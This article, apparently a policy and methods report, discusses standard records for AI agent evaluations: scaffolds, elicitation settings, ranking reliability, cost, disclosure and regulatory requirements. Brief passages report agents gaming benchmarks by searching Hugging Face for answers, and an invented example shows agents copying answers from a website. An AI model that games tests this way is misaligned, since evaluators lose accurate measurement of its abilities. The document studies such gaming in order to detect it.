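| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 | 28 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 | 22 | 10 |
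| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69 | 75 | 86 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 6 | 6 |

Planner-Actor-Rater worked best for the three Claude models, while planner-then-executor worked best for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The models' ranking depends on the scaffold. Gemini leads Opus by more than 13 points with ReAct but trails it by about 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater. If each model uses its best scaffold, Gemini leads Opus by 2 points.

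The defect affected 314 runs, all with Claude models on the two scaffolds that plan first. Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise. The code meant that a model had tried to open a web address no longer in its conversation, because Inspect had removed earlier messages to save space. These runs were therefore probably longer than average and may have involved harder questions.

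Leaving out the defective runs assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest. For Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater, the defect affected 43 of 258 runs. The gap to ReAct is 14 points if all 43 would have failed anyway and 31 if all would have succeeded, so the headline figure of 28 is near the top of the range. If the defective runs are counted as wrong, the largest gap in the experiment is Haiku's at Level 1, where it scored 46 per cent with ReAct and 23 per cent with planner-then-executor.

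Every comparison with the ReAct baseline is also flawed because the tools differed. ReAct had a web browser that kept its state between steps, while Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had a search tool and a text editor instead. Some of Opus's gain may therefore come from the tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Opus's scores differ by only 1 point, but Gemini's differ by 11 and Haiku's by 26, so the structure of the scaffold still mattered for some models.

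The data are also uneven, since 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all for Claude models. In total, 5,907 runs finished.

Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus once the defective runs were excluded, but at Level 2 Opus had the largest gap. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the scaffold won't matter for a stronger model.

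Small experiments can exaggerate scaffold effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports one comparison in which GPT-4o's score fell from 66.7 to 40.0 per cent when only the setting that selects the scaffold changed. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the drop appears to be four tasks out of 15. Repeating an identical run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved its score by two tasks. A record of a scaffold comparison therefore needs the number of tasks and attempts as well as the scores.

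### Ranking models and ranking systems

Before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, people could rarely compare agents on equal terms. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested four or more of their models with the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks. They tested nine models on the nine benchmarks, though not in every combination, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total.

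Hardy and colleagues used a later version of the leaderboard's data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, to test how reliable its rankings are. They scored rankings of complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) separately from rankings of models alone. A score of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same under new conditions of the same kind. The system rankings scored between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark, but the model rankings scored only between 0.148 and 0.841.

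For a ranking of models, the formula is:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models being better at particular tasks, S is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × s) but leaves S/s unchanged. If M and S are equal, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.8.

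On Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely model rankings agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95 per cent interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

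*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from much of the same data, reporting that rankings remain stable when scaffolds change. Ndzomga tested whether a small selection of tasks could replace a full benchmark. The method was to hold out all the agents that used one scaffold, choose tasks using the other agents' results, and use those tasks to predict how the held-out agents would do on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The predicted scores were less accurate, explaining about 65 per cent of the variation in the actual scores.

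The two papers don't conflict, because Ndzomga compares each agent's short test with its own full test, using the same scaffold in both. A high correlation means that the short test is a good substitute for the full one. It doesn't show that a model that leads with one scaffold would also lead with another. Hardy and colleagues measured that and found that it varied widely. Ndzomga's study does support keeping the scaffold as a separate field. The study was possible only because the leaderboards published results for every task, and Ndzomga recommends that all leaderboards publish a simple table with one row per agent and task, including the model and scaffold.

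### Small average effects on safety scores

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that two common scaffolds had little effect on average. The main experiment included 60,112 scored answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Compared with asking the model directly, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for calling two conditions equivalent.

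A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the replies. On multiple-choice questions, the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model received an open-ended question at that stage. In a separate experiment on matched questions, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers moved most scores by 5 to 20 points. A scaffold that gave the model the whole question hardly changed the results. Of 1,100 multiple-choice answers, 772 met the test's standard both with and without the scaffold. For open-ended answers, the counts were 837 with it and 843 without.

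The format effect includes a change in scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and an AI model judged the open-ended ones. The effect still points to a likely cause of the map-reduce result. Gringras had to inspect the text sent to each call to find this cause, because the scaffold's name alone would not have revealed it.

Large effects also cancel out in the averages. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, an average change of 1 point. Someone choosing between the two models for a product with a map-reduce scaffold would need the separate results.

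### What published papers disclose

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, checked how often research papers describe their setups. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, and could analyse the full text of 4,766. The disclosure rates in the full texts were:

| Setting | Papers that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
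| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Tool use | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% |

(The percentages use different totals, because a setting counts only where the model offered it. The last row is 36 of 3,052 papers.)

The share of papers that disclosed every setting rose from 0.60 per cent in 2023 to 3.00 per cent in 2026. An AI model read the papers, so some classifications will be wrong, but full disclosure would be rare even with a large error rate. Papers with accessible full text are also not typical, since half were in medicine.

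Many papers probably don't mention tools because none were used, but a reader can't tell these papers from one that used a search tool without reporting it. A standard record therefore needs an explicit "none" when no tools were used. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. Its three core items, which would take about two sentences to report in a paper, are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on.

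### Accuracy at a price

Scaffolds and reasoning settings also determine how many tokens an agent uses. On one of the leaderboard's science benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues report scores of 30 per cent for GPT-5 and 27 per cent for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that cost about a fifth as much. In most of their comparisons, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy, so a reader who doesn't know the effort setting can't assume that spending more on a run would have raised its score.

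Token price is a poor guide to the cost of a correct answer. Starace calculated that at Level 1 with ReAct, each correct answer cost $0.44 from Claude Sonnet and $0.24 from Claude Opus. Sonnet's tokens were cheaper, but it used more of them and got fewer answers right. At Level 2, the cost ranged from $0.23 for Gemini with planner-then-executor to $1.20 for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater.

These figures come from token counts in the logs and published prices, so an invoice could differ. Providers may charge for failed requests or for web searches that the log doesn't show, and test runs cost money too. A record should state whether a cost comes from logs or bills, and give the date of the prices. If it also includes the token counts, which Every Eval Ever can store, people can recalculate the cost when prices change.

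### Exact values and written descriptions

Most elicitation settings can be exact values, but some also need a written explanation:

| Field | Exact value | What needs prose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot, host and numerical precision | How the evaluator checked a version that the provider can change |
| Prompts | Full text for each role | Usually nothing |
| Scaffold | Code repository, version and local changes | Reasons for the changes |
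| Tools | Name and version of each, or "none" | What each tool returns to the model |
| Internet access | None, listed sites only, or open | How evaluators chose the sites |
| Reasoning effort | Provider's setting and any token budget | Usually nothing |
| Limits | Tokens, minutes, steps and dollars | Usually nothing |
| Context handling | Size of the window and the rule when it is full | How the scaffold writes summaries |
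| Retries | Maximum number and permitted causes | Unusual cases |
| Safeguards | On or off for each known filter | Special access from the provider |
| Human help | Number of interventions, or "none" | What the person did |
| Tuning | Hours for each model | What evaluators tried, and on which tasks |

An exact model name may not identify which version ran. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, could serve under one name versions of a model that differed in numerical precision. Starace used fixed versions of the Claude models and GPT-5.5, but Google offered no fixed version of the Gemini preview. A record should mark a model without a fixed version as changeable and give the dates of the runs.

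A framework's version number also may not fully identify the code that ran. Starace edited Inspect AI 0.3.217 because it didn't let Gemini combine Google's search with other tools. Someone who installed the same version would get an error where the edited copy worked. The record therefore needs to include the changed code or identify a version that contains it. Access to the code also helps people find faults. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results from one customer service scaffold after they analyzed the logs and found that it leaked benchmark data to the agent.

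Prompts can change a model's behaviour in ways the evaluator didn't intend. AssistantBench, a test of web assistance, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then gave no answer even when they had found the right information. If the scaffold makes model calls with new prompts during the run, as map-reduce does, the record's log should include the text of those calls.

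The same tool name may refer to different products. Starace's two planning scaffolds used a tool called `web_search`, which passed requests to each provider's search service where one existed. Internet access can also let an agent find the answers. In the leaderboard's logs, some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. A record that lists only "internet: yes" doesn't show whether the evaluator blocked such pages.

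A dollar limit allows some models far more tokens than others. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues used, one dollar bought about 13,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.5 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. These amounts change whenever a provider changes its prices, so the record should also give the token limit. Effort labels have a similar problem, because each provider defines its own, and "high" may mean different amounts of computation from one provider to another.

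A context rule can apply to only some runs in an experiment, so the field has to allow a different value for each run. For example, when repeating failed runs, Starace added a rule that removed the oldest tool results once a conversation reached 200,000 tokens. The earlier runs had no such rule.

The reason for a retry matters more than the number of retries. Starace's program repeated runs that had crashed or never started, but not runs that gave a wrong answer. Repeating runs after wrong answers would turn a single-attempt score into something close to pass@k. Retries inside the scaffold, such as the rater sending an answer back, are part of the system under test and should be recorded with the scaffold's code.

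A provider's content filter ended 28 of Starace's runs, all on the same two GAIA questions, and the logs didn't show what had triggered it. Such failures are part of how the product works for customers, but they are weak evidence about whether the underlying model could answer. In tests for dangerous abilities, a provider may switch its filters off for an evaluator. A score obtained that way measures something different from a score on the public version. The evaluator may also not know about every filter, so the record's field for filters should allow "unknown".

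Human interventions are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how much each one helped. Typing in a login code and telling the agent that it is searching in the wrong place each count as one intervention, but only the hint helps to solve the task.

### How much tuning each model received

Evaluators rarely put the same effort into every model. According to Starace, METR's original time-horizon paper describes two to three engineer-weeks spent tuning scaffolds for two models, with less work on the others. For that reason, METR treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds. If the bound is tight for one model and loose for another, a difference between their scores may partly reflect how much time engineers spent on each.

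Elicitation can greatly change a model's score. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high. Readers can't tell from the labels "low" and "high" what the evaluators did.

Hours of work are useful to record, but they don't measure how much the work achieved, because an experienced engineer may get further in a day than a new team does in a month. Evaluators should also describe what they changed, how much each change improved the score and why they stopped. They should name the tasks they used for tuning, because a scaffold tuned on the test questions may do worse on new ones.

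Using the same scaffold for every model removes differences in the code, but the scaffold may still suit one model better. Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with help from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study, and warns that this could have favoured that model in ways the statistics can't detect. Map-reduce still lowered scores when Gringras left Opus out. A log of the tuning would let other evaluators look for this kind of bias, but measuring it would require repeating the study with a pipeline built using another model.

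## Should a standard describe AI evaluation runs or also prescribe them?

A descriptive standard would let evaluators run any test in any way, provided they recorded what they did. A prescriptive one would also specify which tasks to run, with which scaffold and budget, and what to deliver. Climate science has both kinds of rule, in separate documents. CF lets each centre declare what it did, while the data request and the shared experiments specify what CMIP participants must do. A centre can therefore use CF for data unrelated to CMIP.

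AI evaluators could divide the work in the same way. One format would describe any run, old or new, and a group that wanted a particular comparison would publish a separate request that builds on it. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to be useful even when partly filled in, because evaluators have rarely adopted schemes that require them to fill in new forms by hand. That is a practical reason to keep the descriptive format loose. A request can be stricter because it applies only to evaluators who join, but somebody has to persuade them to do so.

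### Climate devices and their AI counterparts

| Climate device | Possible AI counterpart | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Standard name | Metric definition | Air temperature exists whether or not anybody models it. A benchmark score depends on the tasks and the marking, so its meaning changes when they do. |
| `cell_methods` | Aggregation rule, such as pass@k averaged over tasks | Averaging over a month needs no judgement about the data. Evaluators also have to decide how to treat cheating, crashes and refusals. |
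| `r1i1p1f1` | Run variant label | Four numbers cover what a CMIP centre usually varies. An evaluator can change a dozen settings, and a provider can change the model without notice. |
| Priority levels | Required and optional outputs | Centres mostly skip variables to save storage and work. AI companies may skip outputs to keep secrets. |
| Shared experiment | Fixed tasks, scaffold and budget | Greenhouse gas levels are conditions imposed on a model. A scaffold does part of the model's work. |

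The `r` number is the easiest to adapt to AI evaluations. Repeated attempts with identical settings are equally valid, like climate runs that differ only in their starting weather, so evaluators can average them. The other three numbers are harder to copy because, even if someone numbered the scaffolds 1, 2 and 3, readers would still have to look up what the numbers meant, as they do in CMIP.

AMIP's prescribed sea surface temperatures are the closest equivalent in climate modeling to a prescribed scaffold, but they have an authority that no scaffold has because they come from observations.

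### The case for a common scaffold and budget

*SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing speech models that fixes every setting before a run begins. In this system, a score depends on choices about how the model runs, including its version, hardware, numerical precision and sampling settings, and on choices about how the software extracts, cleans and scores the output. Two results are directly comparable only if the relevant choices match or belong to a group that somebody has declared compatible. Any later change creates a new run with its own identity, so an evaluator can't adjust a setting after seeing a poor score and quietly replace the first result.

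When Peng and colleagues tested three speech synthesis systems under one protocol, the scores differed from the published ones by 0.02 to 0.52 points, some higher and some lower. Three systems are too few to show how large such gaps usually are, and agents have many more settings that could differ.

Using the same setup for every model can also understate what a model can do. In Starace's GAIA experiment, Gemini scored higher than Claude Opus with one scaffold and lower with another. The token budget can also change the ranking. Suppose model A solves 50 of 100 tasks with up to 100,000 tokens per task and 52 with up to a million, while model B solves 40 and 65. A leads under the small budget and B under the large one. Both rankings are correct, and which one a buyer needs depends on how much the buyer will spend. A committee that prescribed one budget would therefore determine which model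 ranked first.

Underrating a model matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score can make the model look safe. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by prescribing a level of effort instead of a particular scaffold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what potential misusers could do. This rule will go out of date more slowly than a named scaffold, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

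Prescribed setups go out of date. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that the technology changes so fast that detailed rules would be fragile and soon obsolete. For instance, a prescribed scaffold that discards old messages to fit a small context window would hold back a newer model that could read them all. The maintainers could release new versions, as CMIP does with its data request, but they would then have to rerun older models, some of which their providers may have withdrawn.

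The Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada post *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. If the setup is fixed, a developer can train a model for that exact scaffold and task type, and the score may then rise more than the model's usefulness elsewhere.

The best available rule comes from *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Under this rule, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the outputs they compare. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their goal. To find out how well models respond to a particular prompt, they should give every model that prompt. To find out what each model can do, they may need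 to adapt the prompt, since a poor result with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about the model's abilities.

The guide does not cover agent evaluations, even though the choice of scaffold matters most there. Prompting and scoring are also harder to separate in practice. A scorer that accepts only a single letter, like the one HELM used on MMLU, will penalise a model whose prompt leads it to write a sentence. Evaluators therefore still have to check that the common scorer can read each model's answers.

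### A reference run and a best-effort run

Evaluators could avoid choosing between a prescribed setup and their own by reporting two runs on the same tasks. The reference run would use a published scaffold and budget, and the best-effort run would use whatever the evaluator thought would bring out the model's full ability. AI companies that sign the Code of Practice already have to report how scores compare across evaluation settings.

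People ranking models or following progress would mainly use the reference run, while risk assessors would pay more attention to the best-effort run. The difference in results between the two runs would show how much the evaluator's adaptations helped on those tasks.

The best-effort run needs rules too, because if an evaluator tries many setups and reports the highest score, that score will be partly luck. Suppose 20 scaffolds are equally good and an evaluator tries each one five times on the same 100 tasks. If the tasks follow the GPT-5 pattern described earlier, the best of the 20 will on average score about 2.4 points above their true success rate on those tasks.

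The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets of tasks. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune the setup on 70 to 80 per cent, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the reported score. Its guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, this split would make the reported score less precise. A score near 50 per cent from one attempt at each of 25 tasks has a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 5 for all 100. A request should preferably supply extra tasks for tuning and keep the full 100 for the final result.

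Even with separate tasks, best-effort scores from different evaluators won't be strictly comparable, because some evaluators will spend more time on tuning than others. Doing both runs also roughly doubles the cost. Companies will be tempted to advertise only the higher score, which a request can counter by requiring both scores, labeled, in the same record.

### An illustrative request

The following request is an illustration, with invented names, tasks and results. It asks for five attempts at each of 100 tasks with two scaffolds, or 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 runs for each model:

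```
{
  "request": "example-agent-comparison",  "version": "1.0",
  "tasks": { "dataset": "example-tasks", "version": "2.1", "count": 100 },
  "attempts_per_task": 5,
  "setups": {
    "reference":   { "scaffold": "example-loop 1.0",
                     "max_tokens": 500000 },
    "best_effort": { "scaffold": "evaluator's choice",
                     "max_tokens": "evaluator's choice, must report",
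                     "tune_on": "example-tuning-tasks 1.0" }
  },
  "scoring": { "scorer": "example-scorer 1.3",
               "cheating": "fail", "crash": "repeat" },
  "output_priority": { "scores": 1, "instance_level_data": 2,
                       "transcripts": 3 }
}
```

The request fixes the scoring for both setups but fixes the scaffold and budget only for the reference run. An evaluator must deliver scores for both setups but may omit outputs with priority 2 or 3.

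There is a precedent for running each task five times in a study of 14 models described in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The comment recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement because they show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks, which its users can then learn to avoid. Runs on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard cost about $1.84 each on average, so 1,000 runs at that price would cost $1,840 per model.

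One model's results might look like this:

| Result | Reference | Best effort |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 500 | 240 | 310 |
| Average score | 48% | 62% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70 | 80 |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 30 | 45 |

An evaluator who delivers only the scores gives readers the 48 and 62 per cent. The last two rows require instance-level data.

Reading the transcripts can change the score. Suppose a reviewer reads them and finds that the agent copied the answer from a website in 25 of the successful best-effort attempts. The score file would not have shown this copying. Cheating counts as failure under the request, so the score falls from 62 to 57 per cent.

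The main obstacles to sharing transcripts are secrecy and the work of removing sensitive material, not storage. If each transcript has 50,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, all 1,000 take up roughly 200 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a CMIP submission. Task numbers, attempt numbers and scores reveal little, so a request could move these to priority 1 and leave the prompts and answers at priority 2. As in CMIP, comparisons that need optional outputs will cover fewer models, probably those from the more open developers.

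### What existing guidance requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act offers little guidance on what these evaluations should contain. The Code of Practice gives more detail, but companies don't have to follow it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

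The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's most serious risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's capabilities. The company must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. When it updates the report, it must add a version number and a list of changes.

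Five samples can show what a test looks like but will often miss rare behaviour. In the illustration above, 25 of the 1,000 runs involved copying. Five random transcripts would have about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take more than 100 transcripts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing voluntary guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The international network's guide still linked to that draft in July. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft advises evaluators to document their settings and consider publishing results for individual items, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. They want it to treat transcripts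 as essential for safety evaluations. On a customer service benchmark, transcripts showed them that the agents' most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which accuracy scores had not revealed.

The international network's guide comes closer to a list of fields. Under it, evaluators should record the model version, provider, exact code version, sampling settings, prompts and scoring setup. They should also keep full logs for the tested model and any AI grader, and mark whether each log comes from debugging, tuning or the final run. The guide refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft, for the design of agent scaffolds.

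Researchers have also proposed reporting schemes, including Audit Cards, Eval Factsheets and STREAM, which is for chemical and biological evaluations. Reuel and colleagues classify all three as partial reporting frameworks and find that none has a schema for data from individual runs. A report using one of them could describe a scaffold in prose, but software would have no standard place to read it from.

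| Document | Binding? | Machine-readable run data? | Scaffolds | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | No | Covered under elicitation | Scores across settings and at least five samples |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | No | No | Covered | Attempts per item and other settings |
| International network's guide | No | No | Agent scaffolds out of scope | Temperature, top-p, attempts and how to combine them |
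| STREAM, Audit Cards, Eval Factsheets | No | No | No standard field for each run | No standard field for each run |
| Every Eval Ever | No | Yes | Optional | Optional |

The legal duty therefore doesn't specify a data format, and use of the existing format is voluntary. A regulator could connect the two by accepting Model Reports with a standard record attached. That would make it easier to compare companies' tests, even if the records stayed confidential.

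### Secret prompts, hazardous answers and leaked tests

Some evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. A company may regard its scaffold's prompts as a trade secret. A test of knowledge about weapons may contain answers that would help someone build a weapon. Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, so later models can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

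The Canadian post distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the result, but not enough to help anyone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and official evaluators, can get more under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of the weaknesses in their own models. If a dataset is hazardous, evaluators can publish how they built and checked it, along with harmless invented examples.

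Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office similarly receives the full Model Report, except for redactions required by national security law, while the public may get only a summary. This protects sensitive details, but independent researchers can't use the full reports to compare models.

To guard against leaked questions, the Canadian post recommends keeping a large part of each benchmark private. If a model scores 80 per cent on the public questions and 65 per cent on private ones of equal difficulty, it may have been trained on the public set. Evaluators can also put a distinctive string of text in published files so that developers can find them and exclude them from training data, though this works only if developers search for the string. NIST has launched a programme that goes further by testing models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model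 Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it will start with large models that process both images and text.

Checksums allow limited verification of withheld material. An evaluator computes a short code, the checksum, from a secret prompt file and publishes only the code. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the code and confirm that the file hasn't changed since the code was published. The checksum doesn't prove that the evaluator used this file in the test.

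A plain checksum can also reveal short or predictable text. If the secret is a multiple-choice answer, anyone can compute the checksums for A, B, C and D and find the match. Adding a long random string to the answer before computing the checksum prevents this, provided the string stays secret. But two evaluators who add different strings will get different checksums for the same question, so they can no longer match their items. They would have to share the string privately or let a trusted body do the matching.

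A record also needs to explain why a value is absent. Peng and colleagues enter `not_applicable` when a model doesn't support a setting. A wider standard could use five statuses:

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Reported | The temperature was 0.8 |
| None | The agent had no tools |
| Not applicable | The scorer compared probabilities, so there was no temperature |
| Unknown | The paper didn't give the temperature |
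| Withheld | The company keeps its system prompt secret |

A withheld entry can still be informative. With invented values, it could look like this:

```
"system_prompt": {
  "status": "withheld",
  "reason": "proprietary",
  "held_by": "Example Lab",
  "available_to": ["regulator", "contracted_evaluator"],
  "length_tokens": 2150,
  "contains_task_examples": true,
  "checksum": "9f2c...",
  "review_after": "2027-10-01"
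}
```

Readers learn from the line about task examples that the prompt may have helped the model on this particular test. The review date gives the company a reason to reconsider once the prompt is out of date.

Evaluators could easily use "withheld" to leave out anything inconvenient. A request should therefore list fields that they must not withhold, such as the number of attempts, the token limit, the scoring rule and whether the agent had internet access. These facts rarely reveal a trade secret or a hazardous method. A leaderboard could still show scores from runs with a withheld scaffold, but it shouldn't rank them alongside reference runs.

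### Who would maintain the names and versions?

Whether a standard describes runs or prescribes them, it needs common names for models, benchmarks, metrics and scaffolds. People still use even basic terms differently. The international network's guide uses "evaluation" for one set of tasks, but notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. Its definition of an evaluation framework also includes software for agent scaffolding, which a record should list separately.

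New models appear too often for a process as slow as CF's. A register of models could work faster, because an entry needs only an identifier, a developer, a date and any alternative names. New metrics should get slower review, since someone has to check that the formula is clear and that no existing entry covers the same metric.

In CMIP6, each centre registered its own model. AI companies know best when they have changed their models, but some may not register them, and others may not announce small updates. A registry would therefore have to let outside evaluators add entries and report suspected changes. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues match alternative model names and have a voluntary field that shows whether a model or benchmark is still in use or has a successor.

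Version numbers need a stricter rule than ordinary software uses. The international network's guide recommends three-part numbers, in which the last part changes for a bug fix. A program might treat versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 as equivalent, but a bug fix that corrects the answers to 6 of 200 questions can move a score by up to 3 points. The maintainers should flag every change that can affect a score.

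The EvalEval Coalition is one possible maintainer, since it runs Every Eval Ever and can change its schema quickly. It would need lasting funding, as CF's maintainers do, and it cannot make companies take part. The international network has government backing. It published a preliminary list of agreed practices in February 2026 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026) and the full guide in July. Its members would still have to agree to fund a permanent register.

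Formal standards bodies could take on the slower work, such as defining terms like "scaffold" and "attempt", while a smaller group updates the list of models daily. In 2025, NIST released an outline for a general document on AI testing that could include such definitions. The document should fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards, which many countries use.

NIST's more recent work makes a single prescribed test suite look less likely. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft that helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. If a hospital and a bank each design their own tests, their scores won't be comparable, but both could use the same names for the model, the scaffold and the scoring rule.
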